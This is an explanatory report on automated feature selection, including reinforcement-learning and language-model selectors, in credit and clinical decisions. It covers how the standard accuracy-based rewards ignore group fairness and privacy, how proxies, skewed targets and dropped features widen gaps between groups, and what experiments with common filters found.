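# Fairness and Privacy Risks of Automated Feature Selection in Credit and Clinical Decisions

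## What is automated feature selection, and how does a reinforcement-learning agent do it?

A lender holds 150 facts about each loan applicant, such as income, existing debts, late payments, years at the current address and the age of the oldest account. It needs a model that predicts who will repay using only ten of these facts. In machine learning, each fact is a feature, and choosing which ones the model will use is feature selection. The selection is automated when an algorithm, called the selector, makes the choice instead of an analyst. The ten features it keeps are the feature subset.

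Hospitals have the same problem with blood tests, scans and questions. The usual reasons for wanting a small subset are practical. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of common selectors, points out that data cost money to collect, large models cost money to run, and a short list of inputs is easier to interpret; clinicians in particular have to choose among diagnostic tests because time and budgets are limited. But the choice also affects the people in the records. A subset can put one group at a disadvantage even when it excludes race, sex and age, and it can reveal facts that people meant to keep private. Where either harm arises depends a good deal on what the selector is designed to maximise.

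Trying every subset of features is usually impractical. There are about 1.17 quadrillion ways to pick ten features from 150, so a computer that trained and scored a million models per second would need some 37 years to try them all. If the subset can be any size, there are 2^150 candidates, a number with 46 digits. A selector looks for the subset S that maximises u(S), the performance of a given model on S, where S has at most k features. If features have different prices, as a blood count and an MRI scan do, the limit can apply to total cost instead. Nobody can solve this problem exactly unless it is small or specially structured, so practical selectors use approximate methods.

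### Filter, wrapper and embedded selection

Textbooks group feature-selection methods into three families. A filter scores each feature with a statistic, such as its correlation with repayment, and keeps the top scorers without training the model that will use them. A wrapper trains the model repeatedly on different subsets of features and keeps the subset that gives the best predictions. An embedded method selects features while the model trains. The lasso, for example, is a regression that pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model.

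Filters are fast, but many of them miss features that are useful only in combination. Wrappers can find those combinations, but they require a training run for each candidate. Embedded methods avoid the repeated training, as the survey *Towards Data-Centric AI* (2025) notes, but they depend on the model's assumptions about the data. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) reports 129 new or extended methods between 1990 and 2020, of which 55 were filters, 49 wrappers and 25 embedded.

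Reinforcement learning is closest to the wrapper methods. Schäfer and colleagues group it with evolutionary algorithms as a search method, meaning one that scores many feature subsets by the performance of an actual model. The other selectors in their classification use a substitute measure that takes less computation.

### Selection as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. To apply this to feature selection, a designer defines the state as the current subset of features and the action as adding a feature or leaving it out. The designer also defines the reward as the performance of a model trained on the resulting subset, usually minus a penalty for overlap between features.

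In the lender's case, the agent starts with an empty subset, and income might come up first. The agent adds it, the system trains a repayment model on income alone, and the agent receives that model's accuracy as its reward. Late payments come up next. The agent adds them too, and the system trains and scores a new model on both features. After 150 such decisions, the pass, or episode, ends and the next one begins.

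The agent improves its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, from one episode to the next. Most designs store the policy in a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, training moves the estimate slightly towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but occasionally takes a random one because otherwise it would never test subsets it had rated poorly early on.

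The main argument for using a reinforcement-learning agent is that it takes later rewards into account. A simple wrapper that adds the best feature at each step never removes one, so an early mistake stays in. An agent can learn to add a feature that helps little on its own but becomes useful in combination with another. Agents may not learn to do this reliably on real data.

### Three designs, and a newer one

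The early designs gave every feature its own agent. The lender would need 150 agents, each with its own neural network, and at every step all of them would decide simultaneously whether to include their features. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Feature Selection with Decision Tree in the Loop* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds advisers to this design. It calls an agent hesitant if the agent's feature was in the last subset and the agent now proposes to drop it. An adviser, which is either a filter or a decision tree, then compares that feature with the ones whose agents still choose to keep them. If the feature ranks above the middle of that group, the adviser overrules the agent and keeps the feature. Later in training, the advisers are removed and the agents select features without them.

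Giving each feature its own agent requires many networks. Qiao (2025), in *Comprehend, Divide, and Conquer*, calls this approach inefficient and arranges fewer agents in a hierarchy.

A more radical approach is to use a single agent. With N features, choosing the whole subset in one action would require the agent to learn about 2^N possible actions. In *Simplifying Reinforced Feature Selection via Restructured Choice Strategy of Single Agent*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead have it scan the features one at a time and decide whether to include or exclude each. The state must then include the agent's position in the list as well as the subset so far. The order of the scan also matters, because each reward depends on the features already selected, and a different order can produce a different subset. Zhao and colleagues put the features most informative about the outcome first. At each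 step, the reward is the accuracy of the current subset minus the redundancy of the feature under consideration, measured as its average absolute correlation with the other features.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Reinforced Feature Selection via Early Stopping Traverse Strategy*, also use a single agent but train it by Monte Carlo search, which means learning from the accumulated rewards of sampled passes through the features. A behaviour policy makes these passes, and a target policy learns from them. A pass is of little use for learning if it consists of choices the target policy would rarely make. The method therefore tracks a weight ρ. At each decision, it multiplies ρ by the target policy's probability of the chosen action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of that action. A small ρ means that the pass is much less likely under the target policy than under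 the behaviour policy. The method stops the pass with probability max(0, 1 − ρ/v), where v is a threshold that the user sets. With v = 0.5, a weight of 0.4 gives a 20 percent chance of stopping at that step, and a weight of 0.05 gives a 90 percent chance.

Because the agent stops early, it rarely reaches features at the end of the list. Liu and colleagues therefore move the least-examined features to the front for the next pass. Without this reordering, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.75 on a set of insurance records and from 0.76 to 0.59 on heart-rhythm data. The best threshold ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across their four data sets, so it has to be chosen carefully.

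Using a single agent instead of multiple agents saves more memory as the number of features grows. On a forestry data set with 54 features, 54 agents took 1,531 megabytes and the single agent took 1,429. On the heart-rhythm data, with 274 features, multiple agents took 4,759 megabytes and the single agent took 1,520.

All of these designs end with a single subset of features for everyone. Per-person acquisition, in which a system chooses the next question or test separately for each applicant or patient, is a different setting with its own problems.

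The newest variant replaces the small neural network with a language model. In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) gave a seven-billion-parameter model the feature names and some summary statistics and asked it to choose a subset. They trained it with a reward equal to predictive performance minus 0.01 times the share of features kept. That penalty is tiny, since keeping every feature instead of a third of them raises it by less than 0.007. The ten training sets included German credit records and heart-disease records.

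### Do these agents choose well?

On the insurance records, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.919 for the early-stopping agent, 0.890 for one agent per feature, and 0.910 for the best conventional method they tried. On the heart-rhythm data, the figures were 0.756, 0.724 and 0.645. Fan and colleagues also report that their method had the best accuracy on all eight of their data sets. These results call for some caution because four or eight data sets is a small sample and the people who built the methods also ran the comparisons. The designs also share researchers, since Kunpeng Liu and Yanjie Fu co-authored all three of those from 2020 and 2021 described above.

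Elaborate search methods do less well in broader comparisons, though only one of these includes a reinforcement-learning selector. The SelectArena benchmark tested 15 common selectors, none of which used reinforcement learning, on 71 real data sets. Schäfer and colleagues found that scores from decision trees and random forests, along with a simple statistical filter called the F-test, gave the best mix of accuracy and speed. The search methods were slow and ranked near the bottom on accuracy. They were also unstable, so resampling the same data changed the selected features a lot. In lending, the facts that count against an applicant would then depend partly on which past customers happened to be in the sample. The search methods did poorly partly because of the benchmark's one-hour limit. The worst-affected method ran out of time in up to 47 percent of its runs, and the system then filled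 the gaps with random features. A reinforcement-learning selector might do better than these methods, or it might also run out of time.

Memar and colleagues tested a language model trained with reinforcement learning to select features, and it did worse than a conventional method. They measured performance on yes-or-no outcomes by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With about a third of the features, the trained language model's subsets gave an average AUC of 0.799 on three data sets that it had not seen in training. Subsets of about the same size from a conventional tree-based score gave 0.890. In another experiment, they attached plausible names to the wrong columns and used the same language model before any reinforcement learning. The language model followed the names regardless of what the columns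 contained, and on house-price data the share of price variation that the final model explained fell from 0.886 to 0.542.

So accuracy alone does not yet make a strong case for using a reinforcement-learning selector. The reward still deserves close examination, partly because a wrapper that selects features only by accuracy misses the same problems.

### The standard reward, with a postcode in it

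Fan and colleagues give an agent a reward of W(Acc − βR) when it selects its feature and no reward when it does not. Acc is the accuracy of a model trained on the current subset. R is redundancy, the average correlation between pairs of features in the subset, and β sets how heavily it counts. W is a weight. In one version of the scheme, it is the feature's share of all the agents' selections so far, so features selected more often bring larger rewards.

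Take W = 1 and β = 0.1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The lender's current subset gives an accuracy of 0.80 with a redundancy of 0.20, which makes the reward

0.80 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.780.

Now add a postcode rating, a score that reflects how people in the applicant's postcode have repaid in the past. Accuracy goes up to 0.82. The rating overlaps somewhat with income and with home ownership, so redundancy goes up as well, to 0.25:

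0.82 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.795.

The reward has risen by 0.015, so the agent keeps the postcode. With β at 0.1, redundancy would have had to double, from 0.20 to 0.40, to cancel the two-point gain in accuracy.

Comparing two subsets directly with W set to 1 is a simplification. During training, W changes over time and each agent observes only its own rewards. But a selector that records the best-scoring subset it has visited, as the Monte Carlo method does, makes essentially this comparison.

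No term in the formula depends on which group an applicant belongs to, or on what the selected features reveal about anyone. Accuracy is an average over all applicants. For example, a model might be correct for 80 percent of past applicants in both a larger group of 800 and a smaller group of 200. Adding the postcode might then make it correct for 30 more people in the larger group and 10 fewer in the smaller. Overall accuracy would be 820 out of 1,000, the same 0.82 as in the earlier example, so the reward would rise just as before, even though accuracy in the smaller group would have fallen from 80 to 75 percent.

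The redundancy term, R, does not help either, because it compares only features that are in the subset. Race is a sensitive attribute, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on it or that a person may want to keep it private. If the lender has removed race from the data, R cannot penalize a postcode rating for tracking race, even very closely.

The other rewards described above also lack a fairness term. Zhao and colleagues combine accuracy with redundancy, Liu and colleagues add a measure of relevance to the outcome, and Memar and colleagues penalize the number of features. The postcode example is realistic, because the insurance records that Fan and colleagues used as test data contain social and demographic variables derived from zip codes. For those records, they report only accuracy, with no breakdown by group. A few later designs do include a fairness term in the reward,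 among them the one in *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection* (2025).

### Measuring unequal treatment and lost privacy

Three common metrics measure how unequally a feature subset treats groups. An invented set of loan decisions is enough to define all three.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 60 | 42 |
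| Would repay | 70 | 60 |
| Would repay and approved | 56 | 39 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. Here it is 60 percent minus 42 percent, or 18 percentage points. The disparate-impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 42/60, or 0.70. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. The equal opportunity gap is the difference in rates among only the people who deserve the favourable decision, in this case those who would repay. The lender approves 56 of 70 such people in group A (80 percent) and 39 of 60 in group B (65 percent), so the gap is 15 percentage points.

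These measures can give conflicting results. If the lender approved exactly the people who would repay, the equal opportunity gap would be zero, but the lender would approve 70 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, a parity gap of 10 points and a ratio of about 0.86. Whether that lender is fair depends on whether one thinks the difference in repayment is itself a product of unfairness, which cannot be decided by a formula. In live lending, the equal opportunity gap must also be partly estimated, because a lender never observes whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

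The relevant privacy harms are attribute inference and membership inference. Attribute inference means working out a person's sensitive attribute from other data or from a model's output, such as deducing a pregnancy from a pattern of purchases. Membership inference means working out whether a person's record was in the data that a model or selector learned from. If all those records came from an addiction clinic, membership alone reveals that the person was a patient there. The standard reward does not penalize a selector for making either kind of inference easier.

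### What researchers have said about the risk, and who uses these agents

*Automation and Feature Selection Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (RL)* (Sanyasipura Nagaraju, 2025) surveys ten designs, including the agents with advisers, the scanning agent and the Monte Carlo agent. In a few sentences near the end, it warns that features chosen this way can introduce bias in finance and healthcare, notes that privacy also needs attention, and proposes two remedies for future research, neither of which it tests. One is fairness-aware reinforcement learning, for which the reward is the natural place to start. The other is federated learning, in which several institutions train jointly while each keeps its own records. The survey compares results on accuracy, computation required and selection quality, but not on differences between groups.

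A second review from the same year, *Dynamic Feature Engineering Through Reinforcement and Prompt Based Learning* (2025), states more bluntly that work on automated features has largely ignored bias and fairness. It describes the problem as most serious in hiring, lending and healthcare, and suggests building fairness constraints into the reward. It also reports no experiment on the question. Its main concern is systems that use outside text to invent new features, because that text may contain social prejudices as well as facts.

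These sources give no example of a lender or hospital using a reinforcement-learning selector for live decisions about borrowers or patients. Sanyasipura Nagaraju's survey has a section on applications, but in its examples from medicine and finance, such as choosing sepsis treatments, writing radiology reports and pricing options, the agent does something other than select features.

Evidence on reinforcement learning in general also suggests little real-world use in finance or healthcare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists confirmed deployments by domain, but finance appears only as a test on historical data, and healthcare does not appear. *Reinforcement Learning in Personalized Medicine*, a review of treatment optimisation, likewise finds little use in real healthcare settings. It attributes this to poor transfer to new patients, computing demands, and doctors'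 reluctance to rely on advice they cannot interpret. An exception, described in *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, is a system that allocated test kits across 40 Greek border crossings in the summer of 2020 using a bandit algorithm, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning. However, the system did not select the inputs of a predictive model.

Missing code may be part of the explanation. In *How Usable is Automated Feature Engineering for Tabular Data?*, Schäfer, Purucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the code of 53 automated methods and found none for four reinforcement-learning selectors, including the original version with one agent per feature. A bank that wanted to use one of those four would have had to write the code from the published description.

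Still, this is weaker evidence than it looks that lenders and hospitals don't use these selectors. The economics survey explains the gaps in its list by saying that lenders and hospitals cannot safely experiment on live decisions and wait a long time for feedback. Neither obstacle applies to a selector that picks one subset for everyone, because it learns from stored records before anyone uses the model. The agent has finished by the time the model scores applicants, leaving an ordinary model with ten inputs. That model would not belong on a list of deployed reinforcement-learning systems, and a lender has little reason to publish how it chose the inputs.

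## How can a set of features discriminate when no sensitive attribute is in it?

The lender with 150 facts about each applicant can delete race, sex and age before the selector starts. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and it does not prevent discrimination. Other features can stand in for the deleted ones. The outcome the model learns to predict may already be skewed against a group. Some features may be less reliable for one group than for another, and a selector that maximises average accuracy tends to favour the larger group. These problems can occur together, and some are much worse in combination.

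None of the studies of these mechanisms tests a reinforcement-learning selector. The theorems hold whatever method chooses the features, and the experiments concern predictive models in general.

### Proxies, alone and in combination

A careful reviewer would probably notice a postcode, the usual example of a proxy, but combinations of features that act as proxies are harder to spot. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found such a combination in the German credit records, a standard test set of loan applications. In those records, every applicant who was single and wanted the loan for a car was a man. Neither feature alone identifies an applicant as a man, but the two together do. The pattern is presumably a quirk of this dataset, since single women do buy cars, but a model trained on the data can still learn it.

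In the extreme case, two features that each carry no information about group membership can identify it exactly when combined. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that amounts to the following. Every applicant answers two yes-or-no questions, and in both groups half the people answer yes to each. A person's two answers always match in group A and always differ in group B. A check that correlates one feature at a time with group membership would find zero correlation for both questions and pass them, but a model that receives both answers can separate the groups perfectly.

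Data sets vary a lot in how well their other features predict a sensitive attribute. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a sensitive attribute from all the other features. The AUC was 0.79 for whether a German credit applicant was over 25, 0.998 for a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and only 0.68 for whether someone was white from US census data on employment.

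A proxy can do harm only if the model uses it, and a model trained for accuracy uses it only if it improves the predictions. This can happen when the recorded outcome differs between the groups and the other features do not account for the difference. Sometimes the recorded outcomes differ even though the actual outcomes do not.

### A skewed target

Suppose a hospital wants to know who has diabetes, but its records show only whom doctors have diagnosed. In groups A and B alike, 10 percent of people have the disease. Doctors have diagnosed 90 percent of the cases in group A but only 60 percent in group B, whose members see a doctor less often, so the recorded rates are 9 percent and 6 percent. A selector that maximises accuracy on these records may keep a proxy for the group, because the proxy helps to predict diagnosis even though it is unrelated to the disease. The resulting model would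 put group B's average risk a third below group A's, and the hospital would screen too few of the people whom doctors had already missed.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports a case like this. A model trained to predict a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes underestimated the risk in every group, compared with a standard that also counted blood tests. The error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Race was one of the model's inputs, so including the sensitive attribute does not correct a skewed target either. An algorithm that used patients' health costs to estimate their needs had a similar problem.

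Adding features can make such a model worse. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) use the example of arrests, which risk tools in criminal courts treat as a measure of offending. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. A model trained to predict arrests using neighbourhood will still rate that person as higher risk, because they are more likely to be arrested again. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, adding it makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. Adding how often a patient sees a doctor could have the same effect in the diabetes records.

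They also prove a result about when to leave a feature out. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, Z the feature in question and X the other features. Suppose that, among people with the same X, Z correlates positively with Y′ and negatively with Y, or the reverse. Then leaving Z out of a model trained to predict Y′ does not increase its mean squared error on Y, provided that the prediction is linear in Z.

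A hospital can calculate Z's correlation with Y′ from its records, but usually not Z's correlation with Y. It has to infer the sign of the second correlation from what it knows about how the records were produced. An automated selector uses only Y′, and Z is a good predictor of Y′.

### Features that work less well for one group

Even with a sound target, a feature can be informative for one group and patchy for another. Suppose that a payment history in a credit file gives the right prediction for 90 percent of the people who have one. It is missing for 10 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, perhaps because more people in group B pay their bills in cash. For anyone without a history, the model guesses and is right half the time. Its accuracy is

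group A: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86 percent;

group B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74 percent.

Missing entries can also reveal group membership. If the groups are the same size, four out of five people without a history belong to group B, so a column that marks whether a history exists is a proxy for group. Filling the gaps with an average history causes a different problem, because reliable payers in group B who have no file get the same entry as unreliable ones. This arithmetic doesn't measure how large the effect is in real lending or medicine, and Ceccon and colleagues leave biased features to future work.

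### Average accuracy favours the larger group

Discrimination can also arise when the records are accurate and complete and no feature is a proxy. For example, a selector might be able to keep only one of two features for a population of 900 people in group A and 100 in group B.

| Correct predictions | Group A (900) | Group B (100) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 720 (80%) | 50 (50%) | 770 (77%) |
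| Feature 2 | 675 (75%) | 80 (80%) | 755 (75.5%) |

The selector keeps feature 1, and people in group B get predictions no better than coin flips. Choosing feature 2 instead would give 45 fewer correct predictions in group A and 30 more in group B, lowering overall accuracy by 1.5 points.

The selector's choice depends on the size of the smaller group. If group B makes up a fraction b of the population, feature 1 is right for 80 − 30b percent of people and feature 2 for 75 + 5b percent. Feature 2 is right more often overall once b exceeds one-seventh, or about 14 percent. With 850 people in group A and 150 in group B, the same selector would have chosen feature 2, which works reasonably well for both groups.

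A budget of two features would ease the problem but might not remove it, because the model would still need a way to determine which feature to use for each person's prediction. A proxy for group membership would provide one, and would in that case help group B.

### The same feature can reduce unfairness or increase it

Lechner and colleagues prove that scoring each feature for fairness and deleting the worst cannot reliably reduce unfairness, because deleting the same feature can increase or decrease unfairness depending on which other features are used.

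Unfairness is measured here by equalized odds, which compares the groups' error rates. In lending, unfairness is then half the difference between the groups in the share of good payers refused, plus half the difference in the share of defaulters approved. The lender is assumed to use the most accurate rule its features allow.

An example modeled on their proof shows how the reversal happens. Each group contains 100 good payers. The lender's existing features classify almost everyone correctly, but they leave a pool of 50 people whom the lender cannot tell apart, made up of 20 good payers from group A and 30 people who would default. Since most of the pool would default, the most accurate rule refuses all 50. The lender therefore wrongly refuses 20 percent of the good payers in group A and none in group B. The lender then adds a feature that records whether the applicant has spent two years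 in the same job. If the good payers in the pool have done so and the defaulters have not, the lender can approve the 20 good payers, and the gap disappears.

If the lender's other features are weaker, they leave a second pool as well, with 20 good payers from group B and 30 defaulters, all with short tenure. Without the tenure feature, the lender refuses both pools and wrongly turns away 20 percent of the good payers in each group. With it, the lender approves the 20 good payers in group A but still refuses the 20 in group B.

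| What the other features leave unresolved | Equal opportunity gap without job tenure | Gap with job tenure |
|---|---|---|
| The group A pool | 20 points | 0 |
| Both pools | 0 | 20 points |

The theorem covers every feature that meets two mild conditions. At least two of its values must each occur among both good payers and defaulters in both groups, so that neither value determines an applicant's group or outcome. No combination of value, group and outcome may fit exactly one person. For each such feature, some population and pair of feature sets produce the reversal. The feature need not correlate with group or outcome. In the example, one can assign tenures to the remaining applicants so that half of the good payers and half of the defaulters in each group have long tenure, without changing the table.

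A method that scores features one at a time cannot guarantee that removing a feature based on its score will make the model fairer. This applies to filters and to rules of thumb such as dropping the three features most correlated with sex. A wrapper or a reinforcement-learning agent has an advantage because its designer could measure the fairness gap between groups for each subset of features it tries, although the standard reward does not include this gap.

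The theorem proves that reversals can happen, using a population designed to produce one, but it does not estimate how often they happen in real data. The example also shows why a larger gap is not always worse. When the lender adds job tenure in the second case, 20 more good payers in group A get loans and nobody in group B loses one.

Lechner and colleagues also show that any rule that approves some people and refuses others will have a very large demographic parity gap for some mix of applicants. This happens when most applicants from one group are people the rule approves and most from the other are people it refuses. Even when the whole subset is checked for fairness, it can therefore pass at one branch of a bank and fail at another.

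### Why using fewer features can cost a disadvantaged group

Feature selection discards information, which can itself cause harm. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) gives the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. A student from a poorly resourced school who writes excellent essays can no longer show that ability. If strong essays are less common among students from such schools, the college also gains a reason to count the school against the applicant, because the school now helps predict the quality of the unread essay.

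In their model, each applicant has a true value to the decision-maker, such as the probability of repaying. Applicants with the same features have the same true value, whichever group they belong to. Group B is disadvantaged in the sense that the ratio of group A to group B applicants rises with true value. The decision-maker uses only some of the features, gives all applicants who match on those features the same score, which is their average true value, and approves applicants from the highest score down.

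One of their examples shows the effect, here with extreme numbers filled in to make it easy to see. Groups A and B are the same size, and an applicant is a good risk only with both a steady income and a clean payment record. In group A, 90 percent have the income and 80 percent the record. In group B, the figures are 10 and 20 percent, and in both groups the two features are independent. A lender that uses both features gains no accuracy from knowing an applicant's group. If a selector drops the payment record, everyone with a steady income gets a score of 0.74, the share of them who are good risks. The lender could now improve its accuracy by using the group, which would raise the score to 0.80 for group A and lower it to 0.20 for group B. An applicant from group B with both a steady income and a clean record would then score 0.20 despite being a good risk.

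Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, if a rule ignores group membership and treats people of different true value alike, adding group membership makes the rule more accurate and reduces group B's share of approvals.

Their other main result is that every simple rule of this kind has a more complex replacement that is at least as good for both accuracy and group B at every approval rate, and strictly better for both at some rate. This does not prove that using all the features is fairer. Suppose the lender in the example approves 37 percent of all applicants, the share who are good risks. Group B gets 10 percent of the approvals when the lender uses income alone, but only 2.7 percent when it uses both features.

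The rule that performs better than income alone first approves group B applicants who have both strengths, and leaves everyone else with a steady income in a single pool. This treats people with identical features differently according to their group, which the law may forbid when the groups are defined by race or sex.

The same paper gives another example that is more relevant to a selector that can keep only a few features. An applicant is a good risk if they have at least two of three relevant features. Each feature is present, independently, in 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B, and the lender approves half of all applicants. If the lender uses only one of these features, 91.0 percent of the people it approves are good risks, compared with 97.2 percent if it uses only group membership. Group membership is therefore the most accurate single choice, even though it would be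 irrelevant if the lender knew all three features.

Deleting group membership from the data does not remove this incentive. In the same example, a postcode marker that matched the group for 95 percent of people, and was otherwise unrelated to the three features, would give 92.5 percent, which is still higher than any relevant feature would give. Kleinberg and Mullainathan offer their construction as proof that such cases exist, but do not establish how common they are.

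The results depend on strong assumptions. Group B must be disadvantaged at every level of true value, not only on average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which group B has the lower average, yet adding group membership to a simple rule helps group B. Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* drops this assumption and proves a similar result about improving simple rules. The proof measures fairness by counting errors, and gives errors that hurt the disadvantaged group at least as much weight as other errors. It still assumes that group membership is irrelevant once all the features are known, a demanding condition for real credit files. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear formulas, a common form for credit scores.

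### Which bias did most harm in experiments

Ceccon and colleagues compared three of these problems by deliberately damaging training data. They used five data sets of ordinary records and two of medical images, with eight comparisons between groups. In some runs, they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group. In others, they kept everyone but changed favourable outcomes in that group to unfavourable ones, which simulates a skewed target. They never gave the models the sensitive attribute, and they left the test data unchanged. The table gives the equal opportunity gap in percentage points, averaged over ten runs, for four of the eight comparisons.

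| Data and groups | AUC for guessing the group | No added bias | Group absent from training | 20% of favourable outcomes changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Census income, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Census employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Skewed targets did by far the most harm, especially where the other features revealed the group. Underrepresentation mattered much less. Removing the disadvantaged group from training altogether widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight comparisons, the X-rays and census income by sex.

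A model can learn to mark down group B only if its features include proxies that let it recognise group B. Without them, the false outcomes affect predictions for both groups. In the employment data, the model recognised fewer deserving people in the advantaged group as well, so the gap between the groups stayed small although the model got worse. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one at a time, the false outcomes had less and less effect on the gap.

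More data on a disadvantaged group can be harmful if its recorded outcomes are wrong. In six of the eight comparisons with 20 percent of favourable outcomes changed, leaving the group out of training gave a smaller average gap than including it. But the difference was smaller than its margin of variation in five of those six, so this is more a warning than a firm finding.

There are other reasons for caution. Unlike these errors, errors in real records do not fall at random within a group. The test data also carried over any skew in the original records. The German credit results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 points for the 7-point gap.

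The weak effect of underrepresentation in these experiments does not contradict the example with 900 and 100 people. The models in the experiments kept all their features, whereas the selector in the example had to drop one, and the feature it kept was useless for group B. If features predict the outcome in much the same way in both groups, a model trained mostly on group A will probably serve group B tolerably well. The experiments did not test what happens when a selector also has to drop features.

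### When a proxy carries real information about risk

A lender might reasonably object that a postcode carries legitimate information about credit risk. People in a town whose main employer has just closed are more likely to miss payments, whatever their race, and a lender that ignores this will make more bad loans. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding features generally improves prediction of the true outcome if the recorded outcome differs from it only by independent random noise.

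Deleting an informative feature can also widen disparities. Kleinberg and Mullainathan discuss a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr on "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer ask about a record relied more on race.

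Still, the objection only works if the recorded outcome is sound and the lender has no more direct measure of the same risk. Sonna and Grastien suggest judging people by aptitude, meaning a property that matters for the decision and does not depend on the group. Two applicants with the same aptitude should then get the same decision, even if that aptitude shows up in different features for men and women. Their framework assumes we already know which features correspond to the same aptitude in each group, which is hard to know in practice.

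A lender can try replacing the postcode with what it is supposed to measure, such as local unemployment or the applicant's job security. If adding the postcode back does not improve the predictions, the lender can leave it out without losing accuracy. If it does, the improvement may come from a real risk that the lender has not measured, or from a skew in the repayment records. The lender cannot tell which by checking accuracy on those same records.

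## Does automated selection widen the gaps between groups in experiments?

The most direct test is to change only a model's input features, retrain it and measure how the gap between groups changes. Researchers have done this with simple automated selectors and by deleting the sensitive attribute by hand. A related experiment let language models choose the attributes. Selection often widens the gap, though usually by only a few points on the original data, and the same method can narrow the gap on a slightly different data set. None of these experiments used a reinforcement-learning agent as the selector.

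### Three standard filters on six data sets

In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested three filters from scikit-learn, a widely used programming library. SelectKBest keeps the k features with the highest scores, and the researchers set k so that it dropped at most half of the features. SelectPercentile keeps the top 10 percent, or one feature out of ten. SelectFpr keeps every feature whose link to the outcome passes a significance test at the 5 percent level.

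The equal opportunity gap here is a positive number, whichever group did worse. The changes below are the gap with the selected features minus the gap with all features, in percentage points, so a positive change means that selection widened the gap.

On the original data, the changes were small. SelectKBest widened the gap by 2 to 5 points in four of the six data sets, left it unchanged in one and narrowed it by 2 points in the other. SelectPercentile also widened it in four, and SelectFpr in two. The F1 score, which falls when a model wrongly gives or withholds the favourable prediction, changed by at most 0.01.

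Monjezi and colleagues then tested whether these results would hold under small changes in the data. They first used an algorithm to infer which features influence which others. The direction of an influence often cannot be determined from the data. In the Adult data set, a US census file used to predict income, gender might affect occupation, or occupation might affect how people perceive gender. Each choice of directions gives a different causal graph. The researchers estimated the strength of every link, generated artificial data sets from the graphs and discarded records that were too far from any real ones. They call these artificial data sets neighbours of the original data. They then searched for the two neighbours on which the same selector's effects differed most.

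| Data set | Records | Groups compared by | SelectKBest, original data | SelectKBest, neighbours | SelectFpr, neighbours | SelectPercentile, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | sex | 0 | −8 to +23 | −1 to +10 | −44 to +29 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 7,214 | race | +5 | −4 to +6 | −3 to +5 | −7 to +8 |
| Bank (marketing) | 45,211 | age | +3 | −1 to +29 | −1 to +6 | −6 to +96 |
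| Law school | 21,791 | sex | +2 | −3 to +5 | 0 | −2 to +6 |
| Student | 1,044 | sex | −2 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +3 | −3 to +2 |
| Heart disease | 297 | sex | +4 | −14 to +10 | −14 to +10 | −33 to +6 |

The figures for neighbours come from logistic regression. With decision trees and support vector machines, SelectKBest widened the gap by at most 6 points and SelectPercentile by at most 15.

These ranges are close to worst cases because the search was designed to find extremes, so they are not estimates of what a lender would typically see. They do show that accuracy is a poor guide to the gap. In the Bank neighbour where SelectKBest widened the gap by 29 points, accuracy fell by 2 points. Where SelectPercentile widened it by 96 points, accuracy fell by 3.

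Some of the large improvements are also undesirable. When SelectPercentile narrowed the gap on Adult by 44 points, the F1 score fell by 0.50. The model had probably stopped recognising most high earners of either sex, which narrows the gap without helping either group.

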